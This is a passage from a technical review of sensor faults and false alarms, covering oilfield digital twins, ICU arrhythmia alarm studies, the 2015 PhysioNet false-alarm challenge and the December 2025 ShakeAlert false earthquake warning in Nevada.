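### Sensor faults that look like attacks

Operators of a networked plant must also consider that someone may have altered the readings. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments for pressure, temperature and flow. A digital twin, a computer model of the plant, checked whether the readings were physically consistent with one another. A classifier then labelled each six-hour window as normal, sensor fault, weather effect or attack.

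Each simulated episode lasted 72 hours, and 25% contained a sensor fault: drift, a stuck reading, a step, a gain error or bursts of noise. Weather effects made up 22% of episodes and attacks 23%. Faults and attacks ranged in size from 0.5 to 8 units, where one unit is about three times the instrument's accuracy.

Among windows with a visible injected error, the classifier labelled about 16% of fault windows as attacks and another 19% as normal, and it labelled about 14% of attack windows as faults. Some of this confusion is built into the simulation, because a drift in one sensor is statistically similar to an attacker slowly changing that sensor's readings. The classifier recognised stuck sensors every time but identified the correct cause in only 48% of drift windows, 48% of step windows and 54% of noise windows.

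Aljumaily and colleagues set the alert threshold for 0.05 false alarms a day, and testing produced 0.027 a day, or one every 37 days. The system detected 91% of faults, with a median delay of 7.3 hours, and every attack, with a median delay of 1.7 hours. When the alert went out, it correctly identified the cause in only 42% of attacks. Six hours later, with more readings, this rose to 73%.

Physical relations between the instruments contributed most to the classifier's performance, much as the rate channel did for Klymenko. For example, the flow into the shared pipe must equal the sum of the flows from the four wells. When Aljumaily and colleagues removed the digital twin, the classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases caught, fell from 0.82 to 0.58.

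The system failed when it was used without adjustment at another simulated site, which had different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. False alarms rose about twentyfold, to 0.55 a day, and the classifier labelled every alert an attack. The classifier therefore identified 100% of the attacks correctly and none of the faults or weather effects. Its expected calibration error was 0.82, so it was usually wrong and highly confident.

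Refitting the digital twin to 60 normal episodes from the new site reduced false alarms to 0.036 a day. Refitting was easier than it would be in practice because all the simulated sites follow the same equations.

### Why false alarms come with high confidence

In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues built a detector for faults in the electrically driven valves of a rocket engine. They simulated 14 signals, such as motor current and valve position, for healthy valves and for three kinds of fault. A classifier estimated the probability of a fault in each tenth of a second. The system kept a running total of the amount by which that probability exceeded 0.75, and sent an alert when the total passed a limit. In the final test of 900 runs, it raised false alarms in 6% of healthy runs and missed 34% of faulty ones.

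The false alarms had an average confidence of about 0.85, but this alone does not show that the classifier was overconfident. The alert rule triggers only at high fault probabilities, so the average would be high even with a well-calibrated classifier. A healthy run with a fault probability of 0.6, for example, does not trigger an alert, so it is not counted as a false alarm.

An idealised example shows how strong this selection effect is. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every probability above a threshold $t$ triggers an alert. Among inputs with probability $c$, a share $1-c$ contain no fault. The mean confidence of the false alarms is then

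$$\frac{\int_t^1 c\,(1-c)\,dc}{\int_t^1 (1-c)\,dc} = \frac{1+2t}{3}.$$

| Threshold | Share of alerts that are false | Mean confidence of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 0.83 |
| 0.92 | 4% | 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the perfectly calibrated classifier's false alarms have a mean confidence of 0.83, close to the reported 0.85. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer, but those that remain have higher confidence on average. When Basora and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.92, false alarms in their two test sets fell from 21 to 1, while the share of faulty runs missed rose from about 30% to 40%.

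The confidence of false alarms alone can't show whether a classifier is overconfident. That requires looking at all the inputs to which the classifier assigned a given probability, including those it got right. On a test set with the same mix of healthy and faulty data as in training, the detector's expected calibration error was at most 0.05. In the final test the error was at least 0.40, and the detector was overconfident.

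The cause was a change in how common faults were. Faults were present in 75% of the training windows but only about 15% of those in the final test. In training, a probability of 0.75 was simply the average, so it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no evidence for a fault. A probability of 0.85 corresponds to a ratio of

$$\frac{0.85/0.15}{0.75/0.25} \approx 1.9.$$

When only 15% of windows contain a fault, that ratio implies a probability of about 25%.

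These false alarms came from healthy valves whose signals resembled those of faulty valves. The sensors were working, but the data were ambiguous. The selection effect also applies to broken sensors. If a system's alarm threshold is high, an investigator who reviews only its false alarms will find high confidence in all of them, however well calibrated the system is.

### Which faults do most harm

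Klymenko suggests that a learned forecaster could improve the predictions that the program compares with each reading. But faulty past readings can distort the forecast, which could make a later, correct reading look abnormal.

Windmann and colleagues measured how sensor faults affect the accuracy of seven forecasting models on four datasets covering air quality, a wind turbine, an electrical transformer and road traffic. They gave each model 96 hours of readings with one of eight injected faults and compared its forecast with the true future readings. The strongest faults included noise of one standard deviation, a loss of 75% of the signal's amplitude, and a gap covering half the history. The reported errors are averages over all severities, from almost none to the strongest.

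Noise was usually the most harmful fault when the models forecast a single quantity, such as the turbine's power, but stuck and missing readings were the most harmful when the models forecast every channel. To find out why, Windmann and colleagues varied the task on the transformer data. The table shows the factor by which mean squared error rose under each model's worst fault.

| Forecast | Increase in error | Worst fault |
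|---|---|---|
| All seven channels, 96 hours | 1.06–1.45 times | stuck or missing readings |
| All seven channels, 6 hours | 1.19–1.64 times | stuck or missing readings, except for one model |
| Oil temperature, 96 hours | 1.40–1.97 times | noise or attenuation |
| Oil temperature, 6 hours | 5.6–7.5 times | noise or attenuation |

The six-hour oil forecast had the largest relative increase in error because it was so accurate on clean data. Its absolute error under faults was still smaller than the 96-hour forecast's.

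For an alert, the relative increase matters more, because developers usually set the threshold from errors on clean data. Suppose the forecast errors are normally distributed and the threshold gives one false alarm in 10,000 readings. If a fault multiplies the mean squared error by six, the same threshold gives about one in 16. Windmann and colleagues did not count alerts, so this calculation only illustrates what their figures could mean for an alerting system.

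The model that was most accurate on clean data was sometimes more sensitive to faults than less accurate models. On the traffic data, the error of the most accurate model rose 68% under its worst fault. The error of a simple forecast that repeated the previous day rose only 21% under its own worst fault, but it was still twice the most accurate model's error under its worst fault.

### Faults that change few decisions

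A wrong reading affects an alert only if it moves the score across the threshold. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) measured how often this happens in a simulated building. Every 15 minutes for 30 days, a controller checked the measured carbon dioxide in each of 20 zones and increased the ventilation in those that had reached 1,000 parts per million. Saad Saoud compared its decisions with those of an ideal controller that knew the true concentration.

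| Condition | Decisions that differed | Needless ventilation | Missed ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal drift, few missing readings | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Eight times normal drift | 7.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Normal drift, 20% missing readings | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Normal drift, few missing readings, median filter | 6.3% | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Even with eight times the normal drift, the share of time above 1,000 parts per million differed from the ideal controller's 41% by only about 0.2 percentage points, and energy use rose by about 0.3%. The simulated drift went both up and down, so needless and missed ventilation partly cancelled out. Many wrong decisions probably also came when the air was close to the threshold, where the choice made little difference.

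The median filter made decisions worse. It replaced each reading with the median of the last three, which spanned about 30 minutes, so the response was delayed when carbon dioxide crossed the threshold. Klymenko's median filter receives a reading every second, so its delay is only a few seconds.

These results apply to a control system in which errors can average out over a month, whereas a false fire alarm does not offset a missed fire. Saad Saoud also did not test a constant bias, which would push every decision in the same direction, and names it as an important next experiment.

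*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports that removing between 0.1% and 50% of the data from satellite time series did not radically change the classification for most classes. The test used only series that the classifier had already labelled correctly, so it could not show whether missing data makes difficult cases worse.

### How closely injected faults resemble real ones

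Some injected faults have realistic sizes. Windmann and colleagues let attenuation reduce a signal to as little as 25% of its amplitude, and published aerospace faults range from 30% to 70%. But for timing faults, they chose how far to stretch or compress the readings without measured rates to guide them.

The combinations of faults are less realistic. Windmann and colleagues injected one fault at a time and, except when simulating missing data, damaged at most half of the eligible channels. Klymenko kept events at least seven minutes apart. Neither test covers a link and a sensor failing at the same time, as happened before the false earthquake alert of December 2025.

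Injected faults may look realistic to experts but still occur far too often in the test data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (2026), specialists confirmed that the injected star sensor and gyroscope faults resembled those seen in orbit. But each simulation had 1,500 seconds of normal operation followed by 500 seconds with a fault, so a sensor was faulty for a quarter of the time. Precision measured on such data would be much higher than on a spacecraft whose sensors rarely fail.

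Researchers also can't inject a fault they haven't thought of. *ARGUS* (2026), a test of a monitoring system for particle detectors, found that simple limit checks raised no false alarms but caught essentially only the faults they were written for. The paper warns that its detection and false-alarm rates depend on the injected fault models, and that real detectors fail in ways nobody modelled. Basora and colleagues added large artificial shifts to 27 valve recordings, and a separate check for unfamiliar input flagged all 27. They caution that real cases may be closer to normal data and so harder to recognise.

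Real drift can also last far longer than injected drift. The drifts Klymenko injected developed over five minutes at most. In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) used recordings made over 36 months as 16 gas sensors aged. They trained several types of classifier to identify six gases using half of the data from the first ten months, then tested them on the other half and on data from the following 26 months.

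All the classifiers were well calibrated on the early data, but their accuracy and calibration were much worse on the later data. Random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, kept their calibration best. The recordings reflect both ageing sensors and changes in the surroundings, so Jourdan and colleagues could not determine how much of the decline came from the sensors.

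## False-alarm counts from hospitals and other systems in service

The most detailed records of checked alarms from systems in service come from heart monitors in intensive care. In one large count, nearly nine in ten checked alarms were false, but only about a tenth of the false alarms came with an unreadable signal.

### One month in five intensive care units

A heart monitor measures voltages through electrodes stuck to the patient's skin. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms Using Different Methods of Probability and Class Assignment* explains that when electrodes fall off, the monitor detects no heartbeats and raises the same alarm as for asystole, in which the heart has stopped beating. The signal produced by a patient's movement can also resemble ventricular tachycardia, a run of fast beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic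 Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) show one such false alarm, which they think came from a patient doing something like brushing their teeth. Six of the seven leads (voltage traces from different combinations of electrodes) resembled ventricular tachycardia. The seventh showed a normal rhythm, but the bedside screen didn't display it.

Drew and colleagues stored all the monitor data from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients over 48,173 hours of monitoring. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day per occupied bed.

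Four nurse scientists then judged all 12,671 alarms of six audible types. They examined all seven leads and any blood pressure and blood oxygen traces. For example, they labelled an asystole alarm false if a heartbeat was visible in any lead or if the blood pressure trace didn't drop. When pairs of them judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. Fifteen alarms remained undecided.

| Alarm | Condition reported | Alarms | False |
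|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 5–6 seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Quivering with no distinct beats | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | At least six ventricular beats at 100 a minute or more | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | At least six ventricular beats at 50–100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
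| Ventricular bradycardia | At least three ventricular beats at 50 a minute or less | 1,260 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 88.8% |

One patient accounted for 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. Even if all of them were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

### Bad signals, misread signals and rare events

The nurse scientists also rated the quality of the heart signal, calling it poor if noise or detached leads made it unreadable. The signal was poor in 9.3% of false alarms and 0.9% of true ones. An alarm with a poor signal was therefore almost certainly false, but there were so few that discarding them all would have lowered the share of alarms that were false only from 88.8% to 88.0%.

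Drew and colleagues conclude that poor signal quality was not a major cause of false alarms. However, the 9.3% figure probably understates the effect of bad data, because a short burst of movement can trigger an alarm in an otherwise clean recording. They suspect that such bursts caused many of the false alarms but don't give a number.

Three-quarters of the alarms occurred while the signal was good, so the monitors often misread accurate data. In the patient with 5,725 alarms, the heartbeats were too small for the software to detect in six leads but large enough in the seventh. Across all patients, a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead in 91% of false asystole alarms and 94% of false pause alarms. Pacemakers caused other errors, because a paced beat resembles a ventricular one. The monitors had a setting for pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of the patients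 who had one.

Some false alarms result from deliberately chosen thresholds. A US standard requires monitors not to count waves smaller than 0.15 millivolts as heartbeats, so that they don't mistake the small wave from the heart's upper chambers for a heartbeat after the lower chambers have stopped. According to Drew and colleagues, manufacturers choose a higher limit, such as 0.5 millivolts. This makes the monitor less likely to miss a stopped heart but more likely to report one falsely. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers purposely set alarms to a low specificity, which means accepting many false alarms.

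Precision also depends on how often real events occur. For the six arrhythmia types, the monitors raised a false alarm about once every four patient-hours but a true one only once every 34. Klymenko's program had a similar false-alarm rate in simulation, but its precision was far higher because events were much more frequent. If true alarms had been ten times as common and false ones no more frequent, the same monitors would have had a precision of 56% instead of 11%.

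### True alarms that nobody needed

An alarm can be correct and still require no action. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the length at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the alarm limit was 130. The monitor produced more than 30,000 alarms in six days, about half of them for a high heart rate. A higher limit would have prevented those high-rate alarms, whereas better sensors would not.

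*Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* summarises an older study of 2,942 intensive care alarms, of which 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were true and clinically significant. Other authors combine the first two groups. Harvey (2023), in *A new algorithm for an old problem*, cites estimates that 68% to 99% of alarms are "false or nonactionable". The range doesn't show how many alarms a better sensor or algorithm could eliminate.

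*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* summarizes an earlier study of 11,591 alarms, giving 6.4% as clinically significant and the remaining 93.6% as false. The 93.6% is another combined figure, because the summary has no separate category for true alarms that needed no response.

The same paper reports its own count of 1,216 alarms over 200 hours. The share of false alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9% after nurses received training. The number of false alarms fell from about 550 to 255, but true alarms rose from about 140 to 260. Better-attached electrodes alone would not produce more true alarms, so the patients, the alarm limits or the way observers judged alarms probably changed as well.

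### A competition to suppress false alarms

In 2015, the medical data archive PhysioNet and the Computing in Cardiology conference held a competition for programs that could suppress false arrhythmia alarms without losing true ones. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes how the organisers selected 1,250 alarms for life-threatening arrhythmias from four hospitals in the US and Europe. Each recording contained the five minutes before the alarm, with two heart leads and at least one pulse signal, from either arterial blood pressure or a light-based sensor. Entrants developed their programs on 750 alarms, and the organisers tested the programs on the other 500, which entrants could not see. In a second, retrospective event, the programs could also use the 30 seconds after the alarm.

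Experts had judged 801 of the alarms, or 64%, to be false. The share ranged from 6% for extremely fast heart rates to 88% for ventricular fibrillation. In San Francisco, 32% of ventricular fibrillation alarms were false. The competition's website, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015), cautions that these figures don't necessarily represent any particular hospital or manufacturer. The organisers also took at most three alarms of each type from each patient, so no one patient could dominate the data.

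The scoring formula was

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + 5\,FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of true alarms the program kept, $TN$ the false alarms it suppressed, $FP$ the false alarms it let through, and $FN$ the true alarms it suppressed. On the test data, a program that kept every alarm would score 31.4, and one that suppressed every alarm would score 30.4.

The penalty for suppressing a true alarm is a little smaller than the factor of five suggests. For a program whose score is $s$ as a fraction of 1, suppressing one more true alarm lowers the score $1 + 4s$ times as much as letting one more false alarm through. At the winning score of 0.81, that is about 4.2 times as much. The program therefore scores best by suppressing any alarm with less than about a 19% chance of being real. Many hospitals would presumably not want to silence an alarm with a one-in-six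 chance of signalling a cardiac arrest, and a program that met their standard would suppress fewer false alarms.

Plesinger and colleagues won the real-time event, and Fallet and colleagues won the retrospective one. The organisers also combined the 13 best entries by majority vote.

| Program | Event | True alarms kept | False alarms suppressed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesinger and colleagues | Real-time | 92% | 88% | 81.39 |
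| Fallet and colleagues | Retrospective | 99% | 80% | 85.04 |
| Vote of 13 | Real-time | 94% | 90% | 84.26 |
| Vote of 13 | Retrospective | 94% | 94% | 87.04 |

On the 500 test alarms, Plesinger and colleagues' program let through about 41 of the 343 false alarms and suppressed about 13 of the 157 true ones, raising precision from 31% to 78%. A follow-up review, *False alarm reduction in critical care* (Clifford and colleagues, 2016), explains that the program first looked for corrupted stretches in each signal and accepted a channel's rhythm as regular only if it found none in that channel.

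Waiting 30 seconds reduced the share of true alarms that Fallet and colleagues' program suppressed, from 6% in the real-time event to 1% in the retrospective event. Clifford and colleagues call it debatable whether such a delay is acceptable for an alarm about a life-threatening rhythm. The retrospective test used only 250 alarms, so 1% of the true ones is probably a single alarm.

The vote worked only when the programs in it were well chosen. A majority vote of all 38 final entries scored 60.15 in the real-time event, well below the ten best individual programs. The organisers settled on 13 programs after seeing the test results, so the 13-program vote's score of 84.26 is probably somewhat optimistic.

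The competition recordings also provide evidence that noise accompanies false alarms. According to the 2016 review, Tsimenidis and Murray measured the heart signal in the eight seconds before each alarm. The signal was significantly stronger before false alarms than before true ones in three frequency bands mostly outside the main range of a heartbeat. This difference does not show how many of the false alarms the noise caused.

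### Results since the competition

Much of the later research uses the same recordings. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a systematic review, found 28 publications on avoiding false arrhythmia alarms, 20 of which came from the 2015 competition.

*SigmaMedStat* (2026) reports that the highest published score on the competition's measure is 83.08, which Au-Yeung and colleagues achieved with a random forest and measures of signal quality. That is 1.7 points above the 2015 real-time winner's score. On a test set of 500 alarms, keeping about two more true alarms would be enough for this gain.

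Ventricular tachycardia was the hardest alarm to classify in 2015, and researchers have since assembled a larger dataset of these alarms, called VTaC. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* describes the dataset, which contains 5,037 alarms from 2,376 patients at three US hospitals. About 71% of these alarms are false, compared with 87% of the ventricular tachycardia alarms in San Francisco.

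*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) reports the best real-time score on this dataset. Its network was trained both to classify the alarm and to reconstruct the patient's blood pressure with a simple model of blood flow. An electrical disturbance in the heart signal has no counterpart in the blood pressure, so the second task made the network less likely to mistake disturbances for arrhythmias. Using only the ten seconds before each alarm, the network scored 85.1, compared with 80.1 for the best earlier method. It kept 95.8% of true alarms, and its precision of 74% implies that it suppressed more than 85% of false ones.

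Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues also tested the network with faulty inputs. Removing the light-based pulse signal lowered the score by 4.9 points, while replacing it with random noise lowered it by 6.4. For blood pressure, the losses were 1.3 and 5.0 points. The network receives a marker for each missing channel, but the noise was marked as a valid signal. The test was run only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

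*Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (2025) reports a higher result on the same alarms, an area under the curve above 0.96. This means that a randomly chosen true alarm gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one more than 96% of the time. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues point out that this method uses six minutes of data, some of it from after the alarm. It could therefore help staff review past alarms but couldn't be used to decide whether to sound one.

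### Seizure predictions that fail together

False alarms can persist even after people remove bad channels. Müller, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared two programs that predict epileptic seizures in *Coherent False Seizure Prediction in Epilepsy, Coincidence or Providence?*, using recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of eight people and four dogs. For five of the people, a neurologist had inspected the recordings and excluded channels with visible artefacts.

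Müller and colleagues trained two programs on earlier recordings and tested them on later ones. For each ten-minute clip, the programs estimated the probability that a seizure would follow within about an hour. One used features that researchers chose by hand, and the other was a deep network that received the raw signal.

Despite their different designs, the programs tended to make the same mistakes. In seven of the 12 individuals, the correlation between the programs' errors was above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For one dog with a strong correlation, removing the clips that one program got wrong improved the other's results, while removing the same number of clips at random made almost no difference. One patient's false predictions followed a daily cycle.

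Müller and colleagues offer two explanations. Brain activity changes over days and months, so the later recordings may contain states that were absent from training (distribution shift). Alternatively, some of the "false" alarms may have correctly identified periods of high risk that happened not to end in a seizure. The recordings can't show which explanation is right, because they record whether a seizure occurred but not how likely it was. Under either explanation, a different algorithm trained on the same data would probably repeat many of the errors.

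Predictive maintenance software, which warns that a machine part is likely to fail, has a similar problem. If mechanics replace the part after an alert, no one finds out whether it would have failed. An inspection may reveal damage, but a part that looks sound could still have been close to failure. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reports that aviation maintenance companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

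### Missed events and unchecked alarms

The hospital studies covered only moments when an alarm had sounded, so they can't show how many arrhythmias the monitors missed. A program in the 2015 competition that kept 92% of true alarms was keeping 92% of the arrhythmias a monitor had already detected. If the monitor caught, hypothetically, 95% of arrhythmias, the two together would catch only 87%. Drew and colleagues stored the heart signals for the whole month, so researchers could search for missed events, but they would have to examine five and a half years' worth of recordings.

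Bad data can cause monitors to miss real emergencies. On the San Francisco monitors, a noisy heart signal first produced a silent "artifact" message, which happened 538,277 times during the month. If the noise continued, the monitor sounded a warning and suspended detection of all arrhythmias, including lethal ones, so a patient whose heart stopped would not have triggered an asystole alarm.

Drew and colleagues judged only 12,671 alarms, or 0.5% of the month's total. They did not judge the 161,931 alarms about breathing, although the breathing trace was often flat in patients who were clearly breathing. The monitors estimated breathing from the heart electrodes, and Drew and colleagues suspect that this method often failed. Bad signals may therefore have caused many false alarms that the 88.8% figure does not count.

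The organisers of the 2015 competition included an alarm only if at least two experts had reviewed it and two-thirds of the reviewers agreed on whether it was true. The competition therefore didn't test the programs on the recordings that experts found most ambiguous, which a monitor in service would also have to handle.

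## Investigations of individual false alerts

Hospital studies seldom establish what caused a particular false alarm. Investigators of a conspicuous failure can sometimes find the cause, and can also work out what evidence could have exposed the error in time. Their cases are unrepresentative, since most became famous because the error got past several checks and frightened or injured people.

### The Nevada earthquake of December 2025

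At 8:07 a.m. Pacific time on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a warning of a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. Phones as far away as San Francisco sounded an alarm with instructions to take cover.

An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak P-waves and slower, more destructive S-waves. ShakeAlert tries to deliver a warning before the S-waves arrive, which leaves it only seconds. McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues describe the software that went live in March 2024 in *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*. About 1,400 seismic stations send readings to four processing centres, where an algorithm called EPIC makes almost every first detection. It must detect P-waves at four or more stations, and it estimates the location from their arrival times and the magnitude from the size of the ground movement. According to *Implementation of a Machine Learning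 Classifier* (2024), one second of data from one station and half a second from three others can be enough.

Other algorithms refine the estimate as more data arrive, and the software then predicts how strongly each area will shake. The government's Wireless Emergency Alerts go to phones in areas with a predicted intensity of at least 4 ("light" shaking) if the estimated magnitude is 5.0 or more. The MyShake phone app sends alerts from magnitude 4.5 and to a wider area.

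In its preliminary findings of January 2026, USGS traced the false alert to five stations near the California–Nevada border. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned, and a fourth had a faulty seismometer. The fifth picked up local noise, which is common at urban stations like this one but rarely strong enough to matter. ShakeAlert counted all five readings as detections of the same earthquake.

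The system needed four detections to issue an alert. Three came through the Reno link, and either of the other two stations could supply the fourth. Without the link, only those two stations would have remained. This is the shared-link weakness described in the earlier voting calculation.

The stations' arrival times also had to fit a single earthquake, but this is a weak test with so few stations. If the software assumes a depth, it only has to solve for two map coordinates and a starting time, so three arrival times will usually fit some earthquake exactly. The fourth and fifth stations each add one test of consistency.

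The shared fault may have started at a single station. In *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, Graff (2025) reports that Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station helped trigger the alert. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, said this station had caused data transmission problems. USGS's January statement doesn't mention the power system, so the connection between it and the three false readings remains uncertain.

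### Why the safeguards did not stop it

USGS says that ShakeAlert's safeguards against signals like these "proved insufficient", but it doesn't identify those safeguards. Lux told Graff that the system should have discarded the bad data.

For the first five seconds after an initial alert, ShakeAlert limits its warnings to places within 100 km of the epicentre, because early magnitude estimates are often too high. During a 2023 earthquake near Prattville, California, the estimate fell from 6.4 to 5.5 in those five seconds, and McGuire and colleagues credit the limit with keeping unnecessary emergency alerts out of Sacramento. This published safeguard could not have helped much in December 2025, because there was no such correction. The automatic summary that ShakeAlert (2025) produced about five minutes after the alert gives 5.9 as the initial, peak and final magnitude. San Francisco is far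 more than 100 km from Carson City, so the wider warnings must have gone out after the five seconds ended.

A real earthquake in the same region a year earlier offers a comparison. Its figures come from the summary by ShakeAlert (2024).

| | Real earthquake, December 2024 | False alert, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance east of Carson City | 63 km | 23 km |
| Initial magnitude estimate | 5.7 | 5.9 |
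| Final magnitude estimate | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Stations used in the final message | 31 | 5 |
| Wireless Emergency Alert sent | Yes | Yes |

The difference in the number of stations is large, but it would have been less useful when the system had to decide whether to send an alert, because the count of 31 comes from a message sent 20 seconds after the first one. An early-warning system that waited that long would lose much of its value. In the false alert, ShakeAlert predicted that S-waves would reach Carson City about seven seconds after the message, and McGuire and colleagues estimate that people need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, cover and hold on.

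Stations that report no shaking also provide evidence, as in the Chair–Varshney rule. Shaking from a magnitude-5.9 earthquake should quickly reach stations beyond the first five, so a sensor fault is more likely if those stations still record none. This check works best where stations are close together and poorly at the edge of a network, where few are near enough to detect shaking in time.

An earlier change to EPIC may have made it more vulnerable to large false readings. During the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California, the software underestimated the larger shock, partly because it combined stations that had four seconds of data with others that had less than one. Developers then gave more weight to the stations with the longest records. McGuire and colleagues acknowledge that one or two stations can now dominate the first estimate, which makes it more sensitive to unusually large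 readings. USGS hasn't said whether this weighting contributed to the false magnitude of 5.9.

Developers already knew that false triggers were a problem. Since April 2023 they had been running a trial version of EPIC with a machine-learning classifier meant to reject them. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a study of a magnitude-7.0 earthquake off northern California in December 2024, lists the handling of "spurious triggers" among the issues the earthquake revealed.

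Nobody stopped the alert before it reached the public. The slower analysis of full seismic records served as the independent check, and USGS staff removed the event from the agency's website soon afterwards. Operators then temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert. This reduced the risk of another false alarm but left fewer stations to detect a real earthquake there.

### Early accounts of real shaking

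The first explanations suggested that the ground had moved. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reported that at least four stations had detected ground motion and that officials did not yet know what had caused "the shaking". Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* said five stations and added that scientists were looking into a possible algorithm error. On the same day, a USGS geophysicist told Lin that the agency had not detected any earthquake (*ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada*).

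The January findings rule out a shared ground movement as the cause. At most one of the five stations, the one in the urban area, recorded real vibration, and that came from its immediate surroundings. The early accounts treated readings received at a processing centre as ground movements.

In the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry* (2025), members of Congress asked within a week why several stations would report shaking when there was none. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the error to federal funding cuts, while the Department of the Interior called the cause purely technical. The January statement explains which equipment failed but not why it was in poor condition, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

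False alerts of this kind have been rare. MyShake said after the incident that the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019, which would give a precision above 99% if it had sent no other false alerts. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined 95 events to which ShakeAlert assigned a magnitude of at least 4.5 between October 2019 and September 2023. All but one were real earthquakes. Lux told Graff that the December 2025 alert was the first mistaken warning, so the earlier false event presumably did not lead to a public alert.

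These figures count an exaggerated warning as correct if any earthquake occurred. In 2021, people across northern California received a warning of a magnitude-6 earthquake near Truckee that turned out to be magnitude 4.7. During the period that Lux and colleagues studied, ShakeAlert produced no solution for four earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, all at the edge of its network.

### Phantom earthquakes in March 2026

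On the evening of 23 March 2026, USGS's automatic detection system reported several more earthquakes that had not happened. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) lists two off the coast near San Francisco and others as far apart as Yreka, close to the Oregon border, and Shaver Lake in Fresno County. The reported magnitudes ranged from 3.2 to 3.8, below the threshold for phone warnings, so no alarms sounded.

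USGS quickly retracted the reports, but other software had already used them. SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026) describes how the newspaper's earthquake bot published a story about a magnitude-3.7 earthquake off Santa Cruz County. A reader who saw the event on both websites might have taken the second report as confirmation of the first, although both came from the same error.

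Reports at the time gave only the general explanation that signal interference or processing errors occasionally produce false readings. Several phantom earthquakes hundreds of kilometres apart in one evening suggest a common cause, but don't show whether the input was corrupted or ambiguous.

USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* records that malfunctioning telemetry, the equipment that transmits readings, produced a large number of false earthquakes around Yellowstone over two days in February 2011. In May 2015, the instruments worked, but the software mistook waves crossing northern California from a deep magnitude-7.8 earthquake near Japan for local earthquakes, one with a magnitude above 5.

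Seismologists independently checked the reports in both cases. An analyst identified the largest Yellowstone event as false within minutes of its publication. In 2015, the duty seismologist quickly deleted the phantom events, but a software fault prevented the deletion notices from reaching the subscribers who had received the false reports.

Human review can also remove a real event. In August 2011, an analyst accidentally deleted a correct report of a magnitude-3.5 earthquake near San Leandro, California, and subscribers received a deletion notice. USGS restored the information on its website about 40 minutes later, but its software did not send subscribers a correction.

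USGS could reduce false reports by requiring more evidence before publication, but it says experience shows that stricter standards also hold back reports of genuine earthquakes.

### Japan's warning of August 2013

On 8 August 2013, Japan's earthquake warning system warned of a magnitude-7.8 earthquake in the west of the country. The actual earthquake had a magnitude of 2.3, and no station recorded even the lowest intensity that people normally feel. Using the standard relationship between magnitude and energy, the warning overstated the energy released by a factor of nearly 200 million. Alarms sounded on phones and televisions, and the Star Tribune's *Japan issues alert for major earthquake but only minor shake occurs* (2013) reports that high-speed trains briefly stopped.

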